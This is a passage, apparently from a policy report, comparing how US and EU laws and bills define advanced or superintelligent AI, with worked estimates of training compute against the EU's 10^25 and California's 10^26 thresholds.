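| General-purpose model with systemic risk in the EU's AI Act | The computing power used in training, or a comparison with the most advanced models | No |
| Frontier model in California's 2025 law | The computing power used in training | No |

The executive order of 29 September 2026 directed US federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) explains in *What's In A Name?* that the order did not change the legal definition. The usual federal definition, from a 2020 statute, covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. An official can apply it without testing intelligence, but it covers spam filters as well as Astra. The new name could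 cause trouble if Congress banned "superintelligence" without defining it, because a court would have to decide whether Congress meant machines that outperform people or all AI.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, identifies advanced AI systems by the computing power used to train them, with a threshold of $10^{26}$ operations. That definition is workable, but the bill's definition of artificial superintelligence would be very difficult to apply because it includes matching or exceeding human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks. A regulator would have to choose which people to compare the system with, list the tasks and decide what "most" means, and a company could challenge each choice in court.

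*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), in Transformer, describes three later proposals. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards but, like the other two, would let the government block dangerous models. Officials could decide this by testing for particular dangers, without comparing models with people. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. A developer has to know in advance whether it needs approval, so computing power or a published set of tests would be a better criterion than a comparison with people. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Such limits need a scale on which the distance between scores is meaningful. A cap of ten points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, would be enforceable only if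 the law also fixed the benchmarks and the formula, because changing either could alter the measured growth even if the models stayed the same.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, compares AI models with other AI models. It places extra duties on general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. This definition would be hard to apply by itself, since a model might match the most advanced models at mathematics but not at programming. The Act therefore presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission may designate models on other grounds, including their number of users.

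Officials can check computing power from a company's records. A common estimate of the operations needed to train a language model is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training data. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens takes about $3.6 \times 10^{25}$ operations, which is above the EU's threshold but below California's threshold of $10^{26}$.

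But computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example, a developer could build an equally capable model two years later with a ninth of the computing power, or about $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations. That model would fall below both thresholds but be just as dangerous. A regulator could lower the threshold every year, but the rules would then cover more and more harmless models. Alternatively, it could use computing power only to decide which models to test, and base the required safeguards on the tasks those models complete.
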